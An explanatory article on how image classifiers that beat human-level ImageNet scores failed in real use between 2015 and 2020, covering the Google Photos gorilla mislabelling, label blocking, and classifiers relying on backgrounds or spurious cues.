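# Real-world image recognition failures from 2015 to 2020, when benchmark scores passed the human level

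## What benchmark scores measured and why people expected them to carry over

Image recognition is the part of computer vision that deals with naming what a picture shows, such as a breed of dog, a handwritten digit or a sign of pneumonia on an X-ray. Researchers mostly compare recognition programs by their error rates on shared collections of labelled pictures, known as benchmarks. In February 2015 the error rate on the field's main benchmark, ImageNet, fell below the rate that researchers had measured for a person. Yet over the next five years, image recognition systems made mistakes that hardly any person would make. Photo software labelled pictures of Black people "gorillas", X-ray models detected which hospital had taken the scan, and animal classifiers relied on the scenery.

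An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Developers train it instead of writing its rules by hand. They start with a large set of images that people have labelled and a neural network, which turns pixel values into scores using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They feed in some images, compare the scores with the correct labels, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the scores of those labels. Then they repeat this with the next images. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports about 80 passes through the training images, which took three to four weeks for each of its large networks.

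A network with so many weights can do well on its training images partly by memorising them. Developers therefore measure its errors on a held-out test set, which contains images collected in the same way as the training images but not used in training. The error rate is the share of test images that the network misclassifies.

### ImageNet and the human reference

By August 2014 ImageNet held about 14 million photographs, sorted under nearly 22,000 concepts. The yearly competition built on it used 1,000 of these as labels, about 120 of them dog breeds. The organisers collected the pictures by entering the name of each category into several image search engines, in several languages, and paying workers on an online marketplace to vote on whether each result showed the object (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The competition supplied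 about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Teams used the validation images, whose labels were public, to tune and compare their networks. The organisers kept the labels of 100,000 test images secret, so teams sent their predictions for these to a server, which returned a score.

Each photograph had one correct label, even if it showed several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a classifier had no information about which of the two the organisers had chosen. The organisers therefore allowed five answers per image. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the classifier's five highest-scored labels. The winning entry of 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2%, and the 2014 winner, a network called GoogLeNet, had 6.7%. Kaiming He and colleagues then combined six networks and reached 4.94%. In the same month, *Batch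 Normalization* (2015) reported 4.82%. Both papers compared their result with a human error of 5.1%.

The human error rate of 5.1% came from one person. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, with 13 example photographs beside every label name. Karpathy, who co-wrote the paper, writes that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet". A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. An error rate measured on 1,500 images has a sampling margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so the gap between 4.94% and 5.1% is far too small to be statistically significant.

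A person and a program could have nearly the same score while failing on quite different pictures. About 37% of the first annotator's errors came from confusing similar animals or other fine-grained categories, and another 24% came from not realising that the right label was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors on the same images involved very small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and 13% involved photographs with a colour or contrast filter. The annotator made no errors due to small or thin objects and only one on a filtered image, and the researchers did not blame that error on the filter.

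Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases that people find trivial. These caveats were harder to remember than the paper's title, which included the phrase "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification".

Later work suggests the claim was premature even on ImageNet itself. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared models with five people trained for the task. Each person and model gave only one answer per image, which counted as right if it matched any valid label for the picture. Allowing five guesses, the paper notes, can make some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, for example, so a classifier that recognises a turtle can name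 all five. On the stricter measure, the five people were 3% to 9% better than the models of early 2015, and only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. All five also co-wrote the paper and had studied the labels intensively, so their scores show what a trained person can do rather than how the average person would perform.

The labels also had errors. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation images, put the share of incorrect labels at about 12%, and found that a third of the images deserved more than one label. They also revised the category definitions, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, label errors make a difference of a few tenths of a point in accuracy hard to interpret. Accuracy on ImageNet,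 now usually with a single guess, was still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition in August 2026.

### From the test set to the world

A classifier's test score matters because it seems to predict how well the classifier will label new images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption behind that prediction, which is that a model with a low error on the test set will do about as well on future examples from the same distribution. A distribution is the process that produces the images and determines which ones turn up and how often. Recht and colleagues add that the assumption underlies essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning.

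Within the competition, it was reasonable to assume that scores would carry over. The organisers collected the validation and test images by the same procedure and divided them at random, so a network that did well on the validation images was likely to do well on the test images. Unlike the competition images, the photos on a phone have not been checked by a panel of voters to confirm that each clearly shows a nameable object. Many show nothing on the classifier's list of labels, but the program ranks the labels anyway.

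People still had some grounds for expecting good scores to carry over. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the competition's goal was to estimate the content of photographs "for the purpose of retrieval and automatic annotation", which is close to what a consumer photo service does. ImageNet was also large and varied. Recht and colleagues say that claims of human-level performance encouraged the conventional wisdom that models trained on such a broad collection would generalise more reliably than models trained on a small one, but their own experiments did not support this.

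Google's photo search also gave people a reason to expect benchmark results to carry over. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, June 2013) described how the company built the tool for searching personal photographs. Google trained networks similar to the one that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and on its own test set they had double the average precision (a measure of how well a search puts the right pictures first) of the other approaches it had tried. It drew up its own list of labels, about 2,000 at first and 1,100 at launch, and used 5,000 training images per label, where ImageNet had about 1,000. Google turned an academic laboratory's result into a public product in little over six months.

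The training images came from the web, where a picture of a flower is usually a carefully composed close-up of a single bloom. In people's own photographs, flowers often appear alongside fences, people and other plants. Rosenberg reported that the system handled this difference well and made mistakes a person might make, such as taking a donkey for a dog. His account comes from the team that launched the product, and it offers only impressions of how well the system generalised, without error rates. Still, a model design from a benchmark had worked on pictures unlike its training images, two years before Google's photo service made the gorilla error. Rosenberg did not think computer vision was solved ("Not by a long shot").

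The gap between web pictures and personal ones is an example of distribution shift, which is a difference between the images used to train and test a model and the images it is later used on. As the Google case suggests, a shift is not always harmful. It does harm when a correlation the model relied on no longer holds.

Cows and grass are the standard example of a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and a label that holds in the data but is not part of what the label means. Most photographs of cows also contain grass, so in a typical dataset grass is a good guide to the label "cow". The correlation becomes a shortcut if a model uses it to make predictions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites a case in which networks failed to recognise cows on a beach, which suggests that they had been relying partly on the grass. The paper applies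 the word "shortcut" to the whole decision rule, one that does well on standard benchmarks and fails under more demanding conditions. Finding grass in the cow pictures does not prove that a model relies on it, so someone has to change the background and see whether the model's answer changes.

Medical studies call a test internal if it uses new images from the institutions that supplied the training data, and external if it uses images from other institutions. For a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two hospitals, an internal test uses X-rays of other patients at those hospitals, and an external test uses X-rays of patients at a third.

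Prevalence is the share of cases in a population or dataset that have the condition. If 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the prevalence is 5%. A program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right for 95% of those patients, so medical studies seldom rely on plain accuracy. They tend to report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With an AUC of 0.9, a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it 90% of the time. A perfect model has an AUC of 1. Random guessing gets 0.5, as does the program that always answers "no", because it can't tell patients apart. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it doesn't show at what score a doctor should act or how many false alarms would follow.

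All of these figures are averages over a test set, and an average can hide much higher error rates in some subgroups. A subgroup is a part of the test data defined by a shared property, such as skin type, country or the presence of a chest drain. The simplest subgroups on ImageNet are the labels. The 4.94% error rate that He and colleagues reported was an average over 113 labels with no errors and others with high error rates, including 36% for "restaurant", 38% for "spotlight" and 49% for "letter opener".

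### Where the evidence of failure comes from

Most of the systems that failed in these years had never held an ImageNet record, but many were closely related to networks that had. Developers often borrowed a network design that had done well on ImageNet, as Google did for photo search. They often borrowed the weights too, starting with a network already trained on ImageNet (a step called pretraining) and training it further on their own images and labels. A failure in such a system does not change the ImageNet score, but it is evidence against the expectation that a design that succeeded on ImageNet would also succeed elsewhere.

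One of the three kinds of evidence is the laboratory demonstration designed to make a network fail. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position. It had learned to use position instead of shape. Position, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have worked as rules on the training data, and no test with the same layout could have distinguished between them. The researchers note that a convolutional network, the type behind the ImageNet records, could not have taken this particular shortcut. The experiment shows that a network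 can score well on a test while using the wrong rule, but it doesn't show how often that happens outside the laboratory.

Studies of models on real data come closer to answering that. Researchers take a classifier trained on photographs or scans and test it under different conditions, for instance on photographs of animals from new camera locations or on scans of patients from another hospital. They can count the errors and sometimes find the cause by altering one cue at a time. But many of these models were never used in practice, so their error rates may not match those of products in use.

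When a commercial product makes an error, by contrast, the system was certainly in use and the mistake certainly reached somebody. But the error usually comes to light because a user notices it and complains in public, and outsiders don't know how many similar pictures the system got right. Companies also seldom release the training images or the model, so outsiders can't tell how often the error occurs and largely have to infer its cause.

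## Photo services that labelled people as animals

The best-known product failure of these years came to light in June 2015, when a programmer in Brooklyn complained that Google Photos had labelled pictures of a Black friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label, but in 2023 the app still could not find gorillas in photos.

### How a picture gets its tags

A photo service runs each uploaded picture through an image classifier. Its developers set a threshold for each label, and the service attaches only the labels whose scores exceed their thresholds. A picture can therefore get several tags or none, whereas entrants in the ImageNet competition could give five answers for each image. The tags determine which folder a picture appears in and which searches find it.

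The 2013 version of Google's photo search used database entries rather than words as labels, so jaguar the animal and Jaguar the car had separate scores. According to Rosenberg, the team wanted to show only labels it could rely on, so it launched with only the most precise of those it had drawn up. A label's precision is the share of pictures given that label that really show the thing.

A label's precision depends on the pictures used to measure it. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 pictures of gorillas and 1,000 of people, and it labels 900 of the gorillas and one of the people "gorilla". Of the 901 pictures with that label, 900 are of gorillas, a precision of 99.9%. If the classifier makes errors at the same rate on a family's collection of 5,000 pictures, all of people, it will label about five of them "gorilla", and the label's precision will be zero. When a collection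 contains almost no gorillas, nearly every picture labelled "gorilla" will be a mistake.

### What Jacky Alciné found

Google released the Photos app in May 2015. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old programmer, found that the app had labelled a series of pictures of himself and a friend at a concert "gorillas". Both are Black. The app had correctly labelled his brother's graduation, according to WBEZ's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), which draws on an interview with him. He posted a screenshot on Twitter with the words "My friend's not a gorilla", and added that the app gave that label only to his pictures of her.

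Early reports understated the error. The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015) mentions one mislabelled photo, and the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) mentions several. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) reported that the folder held more than 80 photos, which Alciné had taken of his friend at a concert in Prospect Park nearly a year before. The accounts also differ on how he found the photos. In Metz's account, he opened a link a friend had sent him.

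A single wrong tag could have resulted from one pose or shadow, but more than 80 suggest that the network consistently gave this woman a high score for "gorilla", at least in that day's conditions. The photos all show the same person on the same occasion, so the wrong tags are closer to one repeated failure than to 80 separate ones, and we can infer little from them about how many other users had the same problem.

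Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social network Google+, soon replied to Alciné on Twitter that the error was "100% Not OK" and asked for permission to examine the data in his account. USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) reported that Google's first fix did not work, so the company decided to stop tagging any photo "gorilla". According to WBEZ, the solution came 14 hours after the complaint. A spokeswoman said that Google was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Zunger also promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces and on "words to be careful about in photos of people".

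### Competing explanations

Alciné wrote that he understood how such an error happens and was more concerned with why. He told the BBC that he wanted to know what kinds of images and people Google had used to train the system.

In his public explanation, Zunger wrote that recognition can fail when something obscures a face, and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. On this account, the network might fail to recognise a dark face in poor light because the brightness varies too little around the eyes and mouth. Zunger added that the software used to label people of all races as dogs, for similar reasons. In another tweet, which Colorlines' *ICYMI* reproduced, he wrote that until recently the software had confused white faces with dogs and seals.

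*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) reports a different explanation, given by two former Google employees who had worked on the technology. They said Google had put too few photos of Black people in the training collection and missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before release.

These explanations are compatible. A network trained on few dark-skinned faces has also been trained on few of them in bad light, so it would be especially likely to fail there. Zunger's remark about dogs and seals lends some support to the former employees' explanation. By his account, Google had already dealt with its software mistaking white faces for animals, but a user had to point out that it mistook Black people for gorillas. One would expect this if most of the people trying out the software were white.

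Black people made up 2% of Google's workforce in 2015, according to USA Today. If the company had picked 50 employees at random to test the app on their own pictures, the chance of picking no Black employees would have been 0.98^50, or about 36%. The number of employees who tested it is not public, and even if one or two testers were Black, their pictures might not have triggered the error.

The shortage of photos of Black people explains why the network might do badly on their faces, but not why the score for "gorilla" was high enough to pass the threshold, when the app could have given no tag at all. One plausible explanation is that the network had learned a shortcut. Dark colouring around a face-like pattern may have been a good cue for apes in the training pictures, with too few pictures of Black people to correct it. Someone with access to the network could have tested this by retraining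 it with more photos of Black people, and could have tested Zunger's explanation by brightening the concert pictures and running them again.

Google may have done both, but it does not appear to have published a technical account of the error. It explained the error publicly in tweets and short statements, and the Times still had to rely on former employees in 2023. A Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, told the newspaper that working with experts and using more varied collections of images had improved the technology. His statement is consistent with the former employees' account but does not confirm it.

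### The same confusion in other products

Flickr, a photo-sharing site then owned by Yahoo, had this problem before Google did. It introduced automatic tags in May 2015, and within two weeks users were finding offensive ones. The software had tagged a portrait of a Black man "ape" and "animal". CNN reported that a white woman wearing face paint had received the same two tags, and concluded that the algorithm did not seem to take skin colour into account.

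Two pictures are too few to support that conclusion. Face paint changes the colours and outlines of a face, so a network trained mostly on unpainted white faces might fail on both the woman and the Black man because neither looked much like its examples of people. The white woman's case shows that the error could occur without dark skin. Testing whether dark skin made it more likely would require comparing error rates, and nobody outside Flickr could count how many portraits of each kind the software had labelled correctly.

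Flickr also tagged photographs of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym". A fence or a metal frame may well look like playground equipment, and the same mistake would have been merely silly in another picture. Flickr corrected the tags on the two portraits, but the camp tags were still there when CNN published its report. The company said its algorithm would learn from the tags users deleted, so people had to see the offensive tags before the software could improve.

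Better evidence on skin colour comes from a small experiment by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems. A Berlin lawyer had noticed that his iPhone 8 filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril reports that the group slightly altered one of these pictures, which showed cartoon characters. The phone labelled both versions "People", but it also labelled the one with darker skin "Animal". Google Vision, an online image-labelling service, gave only the darker version the label "Mammals". Adding a dark overlay to the skin also produced an animal label for most of the other cartoon characters that AlgorithmWatch tried on Google Vision.

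Only the skin tone differed between these pictures, so the animal labels probably depended on it. The pictures were drawings, though, and the report doesn't give their number, so the result may not carry over to photographs. Apple's label was also generally erratic. A white colleague of Kayser-Bril's said her phone had filed her children under "Animal". Google called the Vision result "unacceptable" and said it was investigating, while Apple did not reply. Kayser-Bril lists several possible causes, including unbalanced training images and racist tagging by human labellers, and concludes that nobody can identify the cause without an independent audit.

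Years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera, which was meant to tell familiar visitors from strangers, mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and Google rushed to fix the problem before release, according to one unnamed former employee who spoke to The New York Times. If this account is accurate, removing a word from Google Photos did not prevent the same kind of error in a later product, but testing that included Black people caught it.

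### Rare errors in billions of pictures

Even a very good classifier will produce some offensive tags if enough people use it. In 2024, nine years after the incident, users uploaded over 6 billion photos to Google Photos every day, according to *Ask Photos* (Selier, 2024). As an illustration, if the app mistook a person for a gorilla in one of every billion of those photos, it would do so about six times a day, or some 2,200 times a year.

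Those errors may not be spread evenly. If they came in batches of 80 pictures of the same person, six errors a day would amount to one batch about every two weeks. Most would also involve the people whom the classifier recognises worst. If dark-skinned people appeared in 5% of the uploads and all of the errors involved them, the error rate in their pictures would be one in 50 million rather than one in a billion.

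An ordinary test set has almost no chance of revealing a confusion that occurs once in a billion pictures. In 100,000 pictures, the size of the ImageNet test set, the expected number of such confusions is 0.0001. Even if the true rate were 3 in 100,000, a test of that size would show no confusions about 5% of the time, and at 6 billion uploads a day that rate would produce 180,000 confusions daily. To rule out a rate above one in a billion with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3 billion test pictures with no confusions.

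Developers need far fewer pictures to find an error if they test where it is likely. If the confusion happens once in every 1,000 pictures of dark-skinned people in poor light, 3,000 such pictures have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. This is why the former employees' complaint about testing is serious, and why researchers later measured error rates separately by skin type. But it is hard to know in advance which groups and mistakes to look for. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told WBEZ that a machine would need "thousands or millions of examples" to catch every type of error that people care about.

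### When a label is worth showing

ImageNet scoring counts every mistake equally, so confusing two breeds of terrier lowers a classifier's score as much as confusing a person with an ape would. A photo service has to treat some mistakes as worse than others, and it can do this by setting a higher confidence threshold for labels that would do more harm if they were wrong.

Let B be the benefit of showing a right label, C the cost of showing a wrong one, and p the probability that the label is right. Showing the label brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pB − (1 − p)C. Leaving the label off brings nothing and costs nothing. The label is therefore worth showing only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

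p > C / (B + C).

If a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, the service should show a label whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the probability that the label is right has to exceed 90%. If the harm is a million times the benefit, that probability has to exceed 99.9999%.

Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, defended the removal of the gorilla label. She told The New York Times that how often anyone needs the label should be weighed against the harm of spreading demeaning stereotypes. A correct label has a small benefit, since it only saves someone a little scrolling, while a wrong one harms the person in the picture and others whom it insults. Kayser-Bril points out that racist scholars of the 18th and 19th centuries, such as Christoph Meiners and Louis Agassiz,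 claimed that people who were not white had a separate origin, and a Black woman whose photo an app files under "gorillas" encounters that idea again.

The same rule can be applied to the label as a whole by comparing the number of right labels per wrong one with the ratio of C to B. For example, a billion pictures might include 100,000 of gorillas and 100 million of Black people. A classifier that finds 90% of the gorillas and mislabels one in a million pictures of Black people as gorillas would produce 90,000 right labels and 100 wrong ones, or 900 right labels for each wrong one. The label is then worth having only if a wrong one does less than 900 times as much harm as a right one does good. If it does more, as many people would say, blocking the label is correct even for a classifier this accurate.

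In another case, Google chose a milder remedy than blocking a label, which was to raise the confidence score needed to display it. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch found that Google's software gave the label "gun" to a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, and "tool" to the same hand under a light overlay. Google apologised, and Kayser-Bril reports that it now displays "gun" only when the confidence score is very high. But a higher threshold works only if high scores can be trusted, and the concert pictures had passed the existing threshold more than 80 times. Checking that labels with a score of 99.9999% are right that often would take millions of examples.

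Blocking has drawn criticism because it does not fix the underlying fault. New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) called it a "shoddy work-around". Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, asked in the Times, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?"

The objection is correct that blocking a label does not improve the recognition itself. The rule only determines whether to show the label for a given p. The network may still give a photo of a Black person a high score for "gorilla", and related errors can appear under labels that nobody thought to block, as happened with "Mammals" in Google Vision. Blocking also makes it harder for the public to see whether recognition has improved.

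These points don't refute Mitchell's case for removing the label. If p is too low, showing the label does more harm than good, whatever else the company does. She supported removing it "at least for a while", which is easier to defend than removing it indefinitely, because a company can raise p by improving its training images and tests. Once p passes the limit, the argument for the block no longer holds, but outsiders have to take the company's word that p has passed it.

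One compromise, suggested by Zunger's idea of words to be careful about in photos of people, is to suppress "gorilla" only when the software also finds a person in the picture. This would keep the label for pictures from the zoo. It would have worked for the cartoon on the iPhone, which the phone labelled both "People" and "Animal". It might not have worked for Alciné's concert pictures, which, according to WBEZ, did not come up under "people".

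### What tests of the fix found

In January 2018, more than two years after the incident, WIRED journalists checked what Google had done by searching a collection of 40,000 images, including many of animals (*When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*, 2018). The app found pandas and poodles easily but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked well. So did "capuchin" and "colobus", as long as the user left out the word "monkey".

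This pattern suggests that certain words were blocked, rather than that the software couldn't recognise primates, and a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was blocking those four terms. WIRED also uploaded 20 pictures of chimpanzees and gorillas, and some of them turned up under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo", because the block removed the animal's name but left other tags in place.

Reporters at The New York Times tested Google Photos in 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. It found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. It also failed to find baboons and orangutans, which it had found in 2018. The only nonhuman primates it found were lemurs, which are more distantly related to humans than apes are.

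Google seems to have widened the block between the two tests. Marconi told the newspaper that Google had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The app's failure to find baboons would not have shown this by itself, since a collection of 44 images can hold only a few and the app might have missed them. Apple's photo app behaved in nearly the same way, and returned results for "gorilla" only where the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. Amazon's app returned a range of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's OneDrive found none of the animals the reporters searched for.

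The newspaper also tried Google Lens, a tool that searches the web using a picture. It returned pictures of other gorillas when shown a gorilla, but did not name the animal. The software could evidently detect what gorillas have in common. Ordóñez speculated that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but did not want to risk another scandal.

Neither test could show whether he was right, because both measured which words the apps accepted, and a blocked word gives no result whether the network is good or bad. To find out whether the network still makes the original error, someone would have to run many pictures of Black people through it and read the scores for "gorilla". Users could not find such pictures with the app's own search. When WIRED uploaded more than 10,000 images of faces and searched for "black man" or "black woman", the app returned black-and-white photographs.

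Google has since changed the search. Ask Photos, announced in May 2024, uses Google's Gemini models to interpret a question, search the collection and examine the results. Since March 2026 Google has been giving users a switch between Ask Photos and the older keyword search, as Android Authority's *Google Photos can finally remember how much you don't want to use* (2026) reported.

There appears to be no published test of primate searches in either mode from 2026, so it is unclear whether the block still exists. The closest evidence is a complaint reported in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026). Some users said Ask Photos often struggles with simple tasks such as finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block or just poor search, since the same users had trouble finding other things.

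Google Photos still seems to refuse some search terms. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported in August that Ask Photos would not search for "cannabis" or "marijuana", and a user said the older search failed on both words too. Searching for "hemp" brought up the cannabis pictures, much as searching for "capuchin" had found monkeys in 2018.

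## Classifiers that relied on the background

Google's gorilla labels may have come from a shortcut, but only Google could have retrained the network to find out. Outsiders can more easily test whether a classifier relies on the background. They can photograph the same species in a new place, or paste an animal from one picture into another, and see how many more mistakes the classifier makes.

### Why the scenery predicts the label

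Photographs tend to show objects in their usual settings, such as cows on grass, ducks on water and buses on roads. Because ImageNet's pictures were collected from the web, it contains many such links between objects and backgrounds.

In ordinary training, the label "cow" applies to the whole picture and doesn't mark which pixels belong to the cow. If most cow pictures contain grass, training adjusts the weights that respond to grass along with those that respond to horns.

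Using the grass also reduces the number of errors. Suppose a collection has as many cows as camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that looked only at the ground would be right 95% of the time, and the best classifier would combine the ground with the animal's shape. If the two cues are independent for each kind of animal, Bayes' rule gives

odds of cow given shape and ground = odds of cow given shape × P(ground | cow) / P(ground | camel).

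If a cow is so distant or blurred that its shape favours "cow" over "camel" by only 3 to 1, a grass background multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, to give 57 to 1. A sand background divides them by 19, to about 1 to 6, and the classifier answers "camel". If the cow is close and sharp enough for its shape to favour "cow" by 99 to 1, the odds on sand are still about 5 to 1, and the classifier correctly answers "cow".

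A classifier can therefore use the ground in every picture and still misclassify only a few. Its error rate depends on how well it has learned the animals' shapes. Training may teach it little about shape, because a network that gets 95% of the pictures right from the ground has few errors left to correct.

### Camera traps at new locations

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested how well classifiers recognize the same species in new places. They used pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild and which are triggered by heat or movement. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing.

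The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with 15 labels such as "coyote" and "bird". The researchers took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even days. They then tested it on pictures that the same cameras took on odd days, and on pictures from nine cameras that were not used in training.

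The network named the wrong animal in 19.06% of the animal images from familiar cameras and 41.04% of those from new cameras. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference. Collecting more pictures at the same cameras would not have helped much. In a related experiment, accuracy at new cameras rose from 80.6% with a quarter of each camera's training images to 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

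The network could use the background as a cue because each camera photographed a different mix of species. If one camera photographs mostly bobcats, a network can do well there by recognising the bushes. To test how much the background mattered, Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to a box around each animal and trained the network on those. The error fell to 8.14% at the familiar cameras and 19.56% at the new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at the new cameras was still more than double the rate at the familiar ones.

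Scenery is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The boxes include a little background, but the cameras also differ in other ways. Some light the scene with infrared and others with a white flash, and animals pass at different distances and angles. In one failure shown in the paper, the network mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84, and the scenery played no obvious part. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the picture the network receives, so the background may not account for all of the 11 points that cropping removed.

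The cows on a beach that Geirhos and colleagues cited are an illustration from the same paper. The team ran three photographs through Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. For cows in a pasture, its top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, it gave "mammal" but not "cow". The service was labelling whole scenes, so "cow" may have ranked sixth for the beach photograph. Three photographs are too few to show how often this happens, and the camera-trap figures are much better evidence.

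The ability to find an animal carried over to new cameras better than the ability to name it. A standard precision score for programs that draw a box around each animal fell only from about 77% at familiar cameras to 71% at new ones. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) built on this difference in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. They reported that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region because both the backgrounds and the species are new. They proposed finding the animals with a general detector, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled pictures from that region. *WildIng* (2026), which presents a model meant to cope with changes of region, still uses the Terra Incognita images, alongside pictures from the Serengeti.

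### Two cases that are often misreported

The most famous example of background reliance is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. For a picture, the explanation highlights the regions that most influenced the prediction. The researchers deliberately trained the husky classifier to rely on snow so that they could test whether such explanations help people spot a classifier they should not trust.

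Many retellings of the husky experiment leave out that its training pictures were deliberately chosen to make snow a cue. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for example, lists the wolf-husky classifier among those that do well on their test sets but would fail in the real world. The experiment shows that a classifier will use snow if its training pictures make snow a good enough cue, but not how often this happens when nobody has chosen the pictures for that purpose.

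The horse classifier's flaw, by contrast, was accidental. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that a classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. The title refers to a horse that, around 1900, seemed able to count but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a recognition competition older than ImageNet's. Its organisers had gathered them automatically from Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, horse pictures very often carried such a tag, and neither the organisers nor the entrants noticed for many years.

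The classifier was a Fisher-vector model, not a deep network, though people often cite the case as a failure of deep learning. Fisher-vector models are an older type that computes fixed statistics from small patches of the picture and trains only a simple classifier on those statistics. The case is good evidence that a shortcut can go unnoticed in a public benchmark. It is weaker evidence about the deep networks that set the ImageNet records, although deep chest X-ray models later learned to rely on comparable marks.

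### Changing only the background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues tested deep networks on ImageNet pictures after changing only the backgrounds. They grouped 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels into nine classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class had 5,045 training images and 450 test images. A program outlined the object in each picture, and the researchers checked the test images by hand and discarded bad cut-outs.

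They then pasted the objects onto other backgrounds. In one test set, each object got the background of another picture from its own class, so a bird might appear in front of the branches from a different bird picture. In a second set, the background came from a picture in a random class, so the bird might appear in front of a coral reef. The background gap is a model's accuracy on the first set minus its accuracy on the second.

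Both sides of the comparison need pasted pictures, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. After training on a larger version of the nine-class set, ResNet-50, a standard network design, scored 96.3% on the unedited pictures, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. The first drop comes mostly from the editing. The second, 14.3 points, is the background gap. Both pasted sets have the same editing flaws, so this gap measures how much the model depended on a suitable background.

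In the study, the gap was 13 to 22 points for models trained on the nine-class pictures and 6 to 14 points for models trained on all of ImageNet. The researchers suspected that ImageNet's finer labels or larger number of pictures might explain the difference. Finer labels shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, and more pictures had no noticeable effect, so the researchers left the question open.

In another experiment, researchers removed the objects and trained networks on what was left. These networks were right about 40% to 50% of the time, both on other backgrounds and on ordinary pictures, while guessing would give 11%. A small part of this accuracy may have come from the size of the hole left by the object. A network trained on objects with black backgrounds got about 23% of the background-only pictures right, even though it could not have learned any scenery.

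For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, because they searched for the background most likely to cause the error. Still, some backgrounds caused the error for many objects. One insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

The researchers also found that, on pictures like ImageNet's, relying on the background helped a network far more often than it hurt. In about 35% of the test set, the network classified the original picture correctly but got it wrong once the object stood on a random background. The background appeared to cause a mistake in only about 3% of the unedited pictures, where the network gave the background's class for the whole picture but recognised the object on a different background.

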